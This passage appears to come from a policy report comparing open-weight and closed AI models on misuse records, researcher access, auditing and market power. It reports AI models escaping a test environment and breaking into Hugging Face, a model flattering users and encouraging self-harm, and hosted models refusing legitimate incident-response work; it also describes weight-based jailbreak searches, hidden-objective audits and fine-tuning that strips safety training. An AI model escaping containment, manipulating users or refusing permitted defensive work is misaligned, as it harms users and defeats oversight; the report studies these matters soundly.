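*public cases = actual cases × share detected × share of detected cases made public*

A host may detect a fair share of misuse but publish only some of what it finds. When people use downloaded weights privately, detection usually depends on a police search, a leak or a mistake. The example below uses invented numbers to show how misleading a simple comparison of recorded cases could be.

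| | Closed model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share detected | 5% | 0.2% |
| Share of detected cases made public | 20% | 50% |
| Public cases | 100 | 50 |

Here the closed model has twice as many public cases but only a fifth of the actual misuse. With other numbers, the closed model would be worse in both respects, and we can't tell from existing records which numbers are closer to the truth. Closed models are easier to use and often more capable, which attracts criminals as well as other users.

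Companies also choose what to report, and reporting that they caught foreign spies makes them look more vigilant than reporting misuse they overlooked for a year.

Records that start from the harm avoid some of these problems. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) cites a Tech Against Terrorism tracker that has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths, though the attackers might have killed as many people without the tools. The total does not separate open-weight models from closed ones. Arrests and prosecutions also come months or years after the events, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

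This kind of record could be much more useful if police routinely noted which models they found on seized computers. It would still over-represent careless offenders, because careful ones can delete the model or encrypt the drive, but it would not depend on a host having seen the crime.

### The lack of a recorded catastrophe

Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The warning is right about future models but goes a little too far about past ones. People would notice an attack that killed thousands, even if they missed its connection to a model. Many people have had open-weight models for years, and some presumably wanted to do serious harm. The lack of such an attack suggests that those models did not make one easy.

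How reassuring this is depends on how often one would expect a catastrophe. If catastrophes happened at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years would be *e*^(−*rt*). The table gives that chance for different rates.

| Average rate | Chance of none in four years | Chance of none in three months |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 2% | 78% |
| One every five years | 45% | 95% |
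| One every twenty years | 82% | 99% |

Four years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against a rate of one per year, but only weak evidence against a rate of one every twenty years, which would still be an enormous risk. The actual evidence is weaker, because for most of those years the released models were much less capable than GLM-5.3. For a model released three months ago, a clean record is very weak evidence against either rate.

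The lack of a catastrophe also shows nothing about smaller harms. A thousand frauds could leave no trace of the model used to commit them, and the deepfake figures show that a great deal of harm can accumulate without any single disaster.

### What the weights made possible

Papers and code were enough to start the deepfake problem, without a trained model from a large company. In late 2017 a Reddit user put actresses' faces into pornographic videos with a program built from free tools, including Google's TensorFlow. In 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an app that altered photographs of women to make them appear naked. He had trained it himself, using code that academic researchers had published.

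But both programs were narrow. The first needed many pictures of each victim and a suitable video, and the second did only one thing. Stable Diffusion's weights gave ordinary users a general image generator that they could adapt to a new person with a few dozen photographs. Stability AI's chief executive put the computing cost of training the model at about $600,000. A business selling fake nudes might have raised that much and trained its own model from the published research, but few individuals could have. Without public weights, most of the thousands of free models for making images of particular people would not exist. There would probably still have been paid services, but police and payment companies can sometimes shut those down.

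Offenders also train models on images of abused children. They could not make these models without weights that someone else released, and they value being able to run them in private. This is the clearest case of harm from releasing weights, and staged access to a hosted model would not have created it in the same form.

The connection to public weights is much weaker for phishing, fraud and ordinary malware, because criminals also get help with these from closed models. Public weights may make such crimes cheaper or harder to trace, but the records don't show by how much. Public weights matter least to a rich state, which can train its own models or steal someone else's, though they may save it time.

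In hacking, the code around a model matters as well as its weights. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster as saying that much of the danger lies in the software that lets a model run programs and act by itself. People can publish that software without any weights, and attackers can connect it to a closed model, as those who used Claude did with their own tools. But no host can cut off attackers who run downloaded weights on their own machines.

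## What outside safety researchers can do with each kind of access

Once safety researchers have downloaded a model's weights, no host can control what they do with the model, and the same is true of attackers. Researchers who work through an API can do only what the developer permits, for as long as the developer permits it. How much this matters depends on the research, because some safety questions can be studied using only the model's answers.

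*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into types whose names auditors still use. With black-box access, an outsider sends requests to the model and reads its answers. White-box access also lets the outsider see and change the model's internal values, including its weights, and anyone who downloads the weights has it. Grey-box access lies in between, for example when an API also reports how likely the model was to choose each word. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built and tested the model, including its training data.

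| Research task | What it requires | Ordinary API | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | Sending requests and reading answers | Yes | Yes |
| Studying internal workings | Reading and changing values inside the model as it runs | Very little | Yes |
| Fine-tuning experiments | Further training, with control over the method | Some, on the developer's terms | Yes |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | The data, or a way to search it | No | Only if the developer also releases the data |
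| Repeating an experiment years later | The same version of the model | Only while the developer keeps it running | Yes |

### What answers alone can't show

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system people will actually use. The behavioural tests it allows also work whatever the model's internal structure, and auditors can repeat them cheaply.

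A limited number of requests can reveal a fault but can't prove that a model has none. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, an auditor who sends 100,000 random requests has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault.

An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently for prompts that produce forbidden answers. The auditor uses the weights to calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, makes one of those changes, and repeats. These searches often find gibberish prompts that no human tester would think to type.

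Looking inside a model can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for flattery, whereas white-box access also allows the auditor to train a small program to predict, from the model's internal values, whether a user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the program fails, the model is probably not representing the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence than many harmless answers, although the program may have failed just because it was too simple.

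An API also hides which part of a system produced a result. When a request fails, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to publish the weights, since the filter would not come with them.

But more access does not always help. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how much of a model it could see and how many requests it could send.

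| Audit task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Measuring how differently a model treats two groups | More requests and a larger auditor |
| Catching a developer who passes off the answer to one input as the answer to another | Access to the model's internal layers |
| Detecting a language model's lies | Access to one internal layer; further layers added little |

Extra access did not always improve the auditors' results on kinds of lies that were not in their training examples. The first two tasks used small models built for the experiment, and the third used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest closed models. Still, they suggest that a researcher who can't see inside a model could sometimes negotiate to send it more requests instead.

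Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which researchers looked for an objective hidden in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, and a team with only an API did not. Because the successful team had the training data as well as the weights, the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

### What researchers use, and for what

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) classified 66 AI safety papers by how the researchers had accessed the models they studied.

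| Research area | Own organisation's model | API | Public model | Several of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

APIs were common only in evaluation, which relies mostly on behavioural tests. Of the 18 papers by academics, ten used public models and five used an API. The search started from papers published by AI companies, so its results probably overrepresent safety research done inside them.

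Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said access often decided whether they could do a project. Others could run their experiments but could not explain the results. In one published case, a researcher based an explanation on the assumption that the developer had trained the model with human feedback, then learned from several sources that it had not.

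CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) is the fullest count of how researchers use open-weight models. It covers about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open-weight model families. In 258 of them, the researchers did something that required the weights. Of those 258 papers, about 67% involved fine-tuning a model, 27% examining its internals, and 27% compressing it to run on less hardware.

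For comparison, Miller and colleagues looked at 129 papers that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3. All involved prompting, and none involved fine-tuning. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned older models through OpenAI's API. The fine-tuning service accepted at most 512 megabytes of examples, offered only a few settings, and did not let researchers see what changed inside the model.

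The 258 papers are in the sample because they needed weights, so the percentages are not shares of all AI research. Many of the papers are about topics other than safety, such as teaching models more Chinese, chemistry or medicine. Still, the contrast with closed models is so large that a different sample would be unlikely to reverse it.

None of the eight families came with public training data, so the sample offers little evidence about research that traces a model's behaviour to its training data. Miller and colleagues point to BLOOM and OLMo as models that allow such research. Researchers can also learn a great deal from the data alone. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found overlooked material related to child abuse, which nobody could have found by examining the weights.

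Public weights have the clearest advantage in replication. UK AISI says one benefit of open-weight models is that they give researchers a base the provider can't alter or withdraw. It also says that some of its own safety research requires weights.

### Whether findings carry over to closed models

A finding about Llama 2 is of limited use if it applies only to Llama 2. The clearest example of a finding that carried over to other models is the gibberish strings that researchers found using the weights of public models. Casper and colleagues list these strings among the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Developers have had years to respond, so their past success doesn't show how well the attack works on late-2026 models.

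Researchers also found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could undo almost all of a language model's safety training. In a later survey of open-weight models, Casper and colleagues note that several papers on this problem also demonstrated it through fine-tuning APIs, so the finding applies to closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning. If a developer doesn't offer fine-tuning, outsiders can't run the test, but ordinary attackers can't exploit the weakness either.

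Findings about a model's internal workings are much harder to check. Miller and colleagues describe how researchers in Singapore found several layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical for safety. Editing those layers made the models better at resisting jailbreaks without making them worse at ordinary tasks. A closed model may have similar layers, but only its developer can look for them. Results don't always carry over even between open-weight models. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data worked for several teams but not for gpt-oss.

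A more basic obstacle in 2023 was that public models were too weak to show some of the behaviour researchers wanted to study. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to know how a model keeps track of words after a user replaces them with letters such as *x* and *y*. ChatGPT did this easily, but large public models struggled, so there was little point in looking for the mechanism inside them. This obstacle is smaller now. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1 with letting independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier, and the best open-weight models have since stayed within months of closed ones in several abilities.

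### Access by invitation

Developers can give selected outsiders more than the public gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 outside evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. They received limited information, much of which they could not verify, and had only days to work. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

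Too little time tends to make a model look safer than it is. An evaluator who runs out of time before finding the right way to prompt a model will report that it lacks an ability it has. Charnock and colleagues add that longer access can correct the opposite error, because evaluators can rerun a test that made a model look more dangerous than it is.

Outside researchers had little freedom even when investigating a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI had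 deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, a reasonable precaution that also prevented anyone outside the company from reproducing what the model had done.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. If the companies keep these promises, a small number of evaluators could go from a few days of black-box testing to better access than any API has offered. The promises do not cover university researchers whom neither company has chosen as evaluators.

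Government institutes have privileged access, but it also depends on the companies' consent. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed models, they could test the closed ones without their outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* says that CAISI has voluntary agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The article questions CAISI's independence because the agency describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and notes that CAISI focuses on national security rather than problems such as privacy. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, in the same month that Amodei promised evaluators more access.

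Outside safety researchers increasingly want to use models as research assistants as well as study them. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns of a widening gap between what lab employees can use and what outsiders can. If AI systems come to do much of the work of safety research, outsiders with older or more restricted models will fall behind, however good their ideas are. Public weights only narrow this gap, because the best models are closed.

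Developers can give auditors deeper access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an API that runs an auditor's own code on the model and returns only the results. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model first. They could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors go into nuclear plants. But some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and Charnock and colleagues note that even word probabilities can reveal a model's size. Still, the OpenAI investigation took place on the company's premises, so the risk of leaked weights can't explain why it was limited to seven questions.

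### Bans and legal protection

Most researchers have not been invited by a company to test its models, and they use the same accounts as everyone else. To test a model's safeguards, they have to try to get around them, which can look exactly like misuse and may break the company's terms. In March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and not to suspend their accounts. They considered the companies' own researcher programmes an inadequate substitute, partly because the programmes were not independent of corporate interests.

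Later that year, Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) called for faster appeals for researchers, stable model versions and an access programme run by an independent mediator. The mediator would address the complaint about selection, since a company that decides which researchers get access can exclude its harshest critics.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still recommended a safe harbour nearly two years after Longpre's proposal. The safe harbour would protect only testers who could show they had followed set conditions, so a criminal could not escape punishment just by claiming to be a researcher. The paper also points out that companies could adopt most of this immediately by publishing permission to test and promising not to retaliate, so a company that sincerely wants outside testing has little reason to wait for a law.

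It is hard to tell how often researchers are banned. Anthropic reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and 42,000 succeeded, which is about 11% of appeals and well under 1% of bans. Neither percentage measures how often bans are mistaken, because some people with a good case don't appeal. The figures also cover all users, not just researchers.

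Outside researchers can lose access through a mistaken ban. In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, the security worker chasepd describes losing access to Claude's website, app and API at once, apparently because an automated system mistook legitimate security work for an attack. Anthropic also blocked chasepd's phone number, which prevented them from opening a new account. This is one person's account, and nobody has confirmed it. But a company that relies on automated checks for millions of accounts will inevitably ban some honest testers in the middle of a project.

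### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Hugging Face's security team ran into a similar problem while investigating the July break-in. The team wanted AI to reconstruct the intruder's many thousands of small actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first tried leading models through commercial APIs. To analyse the log, the team had to submit real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

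The team then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own computers. An analysis that would usually take days took hours. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen passwords and keys mentioned in it left the company's systems.

Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using its own open models for the investigation when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and benefits when people use them, but it has little to gain from inventing a refusal that the providers could check in their records.

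The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct legitimate defence when it is most urgent. It doesn't show that hosted models should have no safeguards, a conclusion Hugging Face explicitly rejected. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that the case doesn't show that hosted access caused the intrusion or that publishing weights would have prevented it.

Vetted access to a closed, hosted model might also have let Hugging Face analyse the log, though it would have had to send the attacker's data and its own credentials outside the company. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security work only after the attack. OpenAI had run the models that broke in with fewer refusals for an internal test, but Hugging Face could not reduce a hosted model's refusals to investigate the attack.

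Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose a model they can run themselves and check it before an emergency. This is good advice for organisations that can afford to do so. Forkast reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, and one reader of Hugging Face's post asked whether a 27-billion-weight model would be good enough for smaller companies under attack.

### Many eyes

Supporters of open-weight models often borrow an argument from open source software. Eric Raymond, who later co-founded the Open Source Initiative, wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Zuckerberg's claim that open models should cause fewer accidents rests on the same idea. The argument works only if enough people can inspect a model and understand what they find, and someone can fix the problems.

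The hardware alone excludes most people from studying the largest models. The table assumes two bytes per weight and graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. It leaves out the extra memory a model needs while running.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Llama 2 | 7 billion | 14 gigabytes | 1 |
| Largest Llama 2 | 70 billion | 140 gigabytes | 2 |
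| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1,488 gigabytes | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 gigabytes | 70 |

Compressing a model reduces the hardware needed to run it, but also alters the model, so a researcher may study faults that the original doesn't have. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes several times as much memory as running it. Most of the models in Miller and colleagues' survey had between 7 and 70 billion weights, a size that a university laboratory can usually manage. Tse and colleagues argue that the computing power and expertise needed for the largest open-weight models will limit misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. These requirements also limit who can check those models for faults.

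Skill is also a constraint. A programmer reading source code can sometimes find the faulty line, but a model's weights are billions of unlabeled numbers. Finding the cause of a bad answer is a research project for which the methods are still immature, and most people who download a model will never attempt it.

But many people can notice bad behaviour without the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. According to Casper and colleagues' survey, outside evaluators then found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could do this for all its users because they were all using its copy of the model.

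OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Corrected versions reach only the people who choose to install them. Tse and colleagues warn that many applications may depend on the same base model, so one uncorrected fault can cause failures in all of them.

The "many eyes" argument therefore applies better to finding faults than to fixing them. Outsiders with access to weights have found weaknesses that developers missed or did not publish, some of which also affected closed models. But the fixes mostly benefit later models and users who choose to update. When a published model already contains dangerous knowledge, more scrutiny may even help attackers, since they can use a paper on where a safeguard is located to remove it.

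## Who gains power: evidence from markets, downloads and licences

The cost of hardware limits who can check a large model for faults, and it limits who can build one even more. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, made this part of a broad critique of open AI, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in 2024. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training a large model from scratch takes computing power, data and skilled people, and offering it to millions of users takes still more computing power.
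2. Only a few organisations have all of these, and almost all of them are companies.
3. A company that publishes code or weights gives away something it made with those resources but keeps the resources.
4. Outsiders test and improve what the company published and get used to its tools, so the company gets free labour and a say over industry standards.
5. When politicians consider regulating the company, it can point to its openness.

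Widder and colleagues accept that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend powerful models. But they conclude that openness alone does not bring democratic access or meaningful competition.

Statements from companies support the fourth step. Osborne quotes a leaked Google memo that advised the company to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us", and Meta's Nick Clegg, who said after the release of Llama 2 that "Openness isn't altruism". But Clegg also said that openness creates a flourishing market that benefits many others. A company can profit from a release without making anyone worse off.

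Supporters of open weights reply that several companies can host the same model, so they have to compete on price. A customer who has downloaded a model keeps it if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt, and a small company can adapt a model it could not have trained itself. In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) thinks leading firms open their models to win markets, but that competition between them can still spread technology and skills to others, even when they release only parts of their models.

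The two sides are often talking about different kinds of power. A release might help many more people use AI without helping them build it, and the developer might still set the terms for both.

### Building models

Downloads give some idea of whose models people want. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted one download per user per day. For most comparisons they left out models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. Four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face, which let the team use more precise records than the public ones.

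Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal, and the share of developers outside the top 20 had grown from about 20% to more than half. The table covers a smaller sample, the most downloaded models of each week.

| Share of downloads | 2022 and earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models from companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Models from individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
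| Models from universities and non-profits | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Models with training data that others can obtain | 79.3% | 39.8% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding up the results. One developer with 60% of the market adds 0.36 to the total, while three with 20% each add only 0.12 together. By this measure, concentration on Hugging Face fell until 2024 and began to rise again in 2025. That year, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together had about 14% of recent downloads. Chinese developers had 17.1%, overtaking American developers, who had 15.8%, for the first time. Individuals with no stated affiliation had about twice the share of either group.

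Many of those individuals adapt models that others trained. The most downloaded account in the year to August 2025, with 16.4% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, which converts other developers' models into formats that run more efficiently. Such an account influences which models people can easily run but has little influence over what the models can do. The median downloaded model in 2025 had only 406 million weights, while the mean was 20.8 billion, because a minority of users run very large models.

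Widder and colleagues are right that openness has not given most people the means to train a leading model. But Google, Meta and OpenAI lost their dominance of open models within about three years, which is hard to explain if openness mainly entrenches the firms that practise it. The most successful companies that replaced them are also well funded, so the change looks more like competition among large firms than a general spread of power.

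Developers now publish less training data, which makes it harder to build models but has little effect on people who only adapt existing ones. The power to build models may therefore have become more concentrated while the power to adapt them spread.

### Tools and distribution

Widder and colleagues' concern about standards applies most directly to tools. Smith and colleagues argue that whoever controls a tool such as PyTorch can influence which designs and tests researchers use by default. Meta has since handed PyTorch to a foundation, but that does not guarantee equal influence. OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services, also belongs to a foundation, yet a study cited by Osborne found that about 10% of the companies involved made 80% of the changes.

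Programmers who dislike how a company runs an open source tool can copy the code and develop it themselves. People who dislike how Moonshot AI runs Kimi K3 can keep using and fine-tuning their copies, but they don't have the data or the money to train its successor. Open weights therefore leave users more dependent on the developer's next release than open source code does. Governments can reduce dependence on companies for software tools fairly cheaply. Smith and colleagues note that the French government has funded the core developers of scikit-learn, a free machine learning library with more than 3.5 billion downloads. Funding a new leading model every few months would cost far more.

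Distribution may also become more concentrated. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) lists reports that Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia sells the chips that most developers train on and publishes its own open-weight models. If the sale goes through, it will also own the main site where its competitors publish theirs. Those competitors could publish elsewhere, but they would have to persuade users to follow.

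### Using models

The evidence on prices is better for supporters of openness. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, as saying that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for up to 50 times less. At the maximum saving, a company that moved 95% of its requests to a cheaper model would cut its bill by about 93%, if all its requests were the same length. Most savings are probably smaller, and Mozilla campaigns for open technology.

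Measures of how much people use open-weight models disagree because they cover different customers.

| Measure | Result | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, in July 2026 | The five most used models were all Chinese and open-weight | Customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Businesses paying for AI in July 2026, from records of the finance company Ramp | 6.1% paid a platform that hosts such models, up from 4.5% in January; 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% OpenAI | Models that companies download and run themselves |
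| An earlier study cited by Longpre and colleagues | Closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue | Private use, and everything since 2025 |

Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's figures but decided against it, because the site has a limited set of users and is biased towards models unavailable through an API elsewhere. Ramp's figures better represent ordinary American businesses, but they are a poor measure of how many use a product that is free to download.

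Revenue affects who can build the next model. According to Nolan, DeepSeek took in about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026 and lost about $106 million. It was trying to raise $7.4 billion from investors. A developer that is losing money can give its models away only while investors or a government are willing to fund it.

Customers seem to have gained some bargaining power over suppliers of closed models, because they can now switch to open ones. Thomson Reuters built a model on Alibaba's Qwen for document review that it had been doing with Claude. Harvey, a legal technology company with OpenAI among its investors, trained Kimi K3 further and announced that the result beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, though Harvey has an interest in that comparison.

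Nolan also reports that Fable 5, at roughly $10 per million tokens, made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, infers that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. That limits what a leading developer can charge, but the cheaper model was usually another of Anthropic's own, so open weights may be only part of the reason.

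The OECD's papers support both sides. *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) warns of significant risks to competition in AI as a whole, but finds that large language models have improved and become cheaper, and that the technology giants face some competition from specialists. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* reports an estimate from *Benefits of AI openness*, an OECD discussion paper for the G7, that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance when they come out, often at a much lower price.

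The discussion paper also compared 33 countries and found higher economic growth in those with more open source AI activity. But it measured activity by contributions to GitHub, so the finding concerns code more than weights. Faster-growing countries may also just have more money to spend on programmers. In May 2026, G7 ministers cited the paper on the value for money and "strategic digital autonomy" that openness offers. They said that the risks, which the OECD had left out of the paper's scope, needed further work.

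### American companies and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. According to the press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), they also examined whether American businesses had any choice besides expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

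In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee compare these models to equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. Small American phone companies bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that Chinese developers are running at a loss, with state help, to make other countries dependent on them. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

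IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

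The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A company under investigation has a reason to play down its dependence, but even six months is much less than the years it took to replace Huawei's equipment. IANS also notes that a business can keep using a downloaded model after the developer changes the terms for newer versions.

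Dependence on a model is harder to manage when customers don't know they are using it. Anysphere sells a coding model, Composer 2, under its own name, and its customers learned that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot AI model only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The chairmen want products to come with an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside, which would help customers see what they depend on, whatever country a model comes from.

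*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and building American open-weight models. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, had quoted experts who called the inquiry political and said it would raise American companies' costs. The chairmen partly agree about costs, conceding that no American developer yet matches the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility. Their plan for American alternatives shows that they object much more to Chinese suppliers than to businesses relying on open weights.

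Relying on a closed model can be riskier for foreign customers because their access can be suspended, as happened with Fable 5. The chairmen cite reports that Beijing has also considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, but this could not affect copies people had already downloaded.

### What licences take back

A licence shows which customers a developer still wants some control over. Under the Llama 2 licence, any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse. Few companies were that large, and several were Meta's rivals. Most of the clauses Chinese developers have added since 2025 have much lower thresholds.

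| Model | Who has to comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the model's name |
| MiniMax M3, 2026 | Businesses with over $20 million in revenue | Sign a separate agreement |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hosts whose corporate group takes in over $20 million in 12 months | Sign a separate agreement |
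| Qwen3.8-Max, 2026 | Hosts with over $50 million in revenue | Sign a separate agreement |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hosts whose corporate group takes in over $10 billion in 12 months | Pass Z.ai's security review |

The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository also keeps the duty to display the name. It exempts companies that use the model only internally and people who use it through Moonshot-certified hosts. The details for MiniMax and Qwen come from *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Huxiu notes that Moonshot's clause would not cover a start-up earning $19 million a year entirely from hosting models, while a cloud company with billions in revenue would have to comply from its first day of hosting Kimi K3.

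Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. But Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of access to models, took in only about $7.7 million in 2025. The clause therefore applies mainly to large cloud companies, many of them American.

Moonshot needs other companies to host its model. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing power. Publishing the weights let the model spread through other companies' machines. That fits Widder and colleagues' argument that open AI benefits the owners of computing power. Moonshot's licence is an attempt to recover some of the money those companies make from the model.

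Goldman Sachs has suggested that Chinese developers could charge cloud companies to host their models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). By late August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from its model Kimi K3. A host that gave up 30% would have to charge about 43% more to keep the same amount (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). The revenue share could therefore weaken the price competition that supporters of open weights count on. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026) found seven hosts offering Kimi K3, most of them at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Prices from a single day don't show whether hosts will undercut Moonshot later.

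Restrictive licences might also put users off. Forkast suggests that Kimi K3's licence has held back its downloads, which stood at 2.78 million. GLM-5.3-Flash, which has the plain MIT licence, had 441,000, but it had been out for much less time, so comparing the two shows very little. Comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.3-Flash is fairer because Z.ai released them in the same week. noze counted 94,403 downloads for GLM-5.3, which has a restrictive licence, and 441,348 for GLM-5.3-Flash. But GLM-5.3-Flash is also less than half the size, which probably explains more of the difference than the licence does, since the security review in GLM-5.3's licence affects so few companies.

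*Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) points out that Google and Meta have moved to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while leading Chinese developers have made their licences stricter. One explanation is that companies offer generous terms when they are trying to catch up and ask for more once customers want their models. This would fit Foster's view that openness is a way to win markets. DeepSeek is a partial exception because it kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro, although Huxiu reports that it raised the model's peak-time API price by 350%.

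Developers also influence what a model will say, and most licences don't mention this. Smith and colleagues note that users found DeepSeek's model would not discuss Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army killed protesters in 1989. Someone with the weights can try to train the model to discuss it, but most people use apps, where they have to accept the choices of the developer or of whichever company adapted the model.

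### Who gets the strongest tools first

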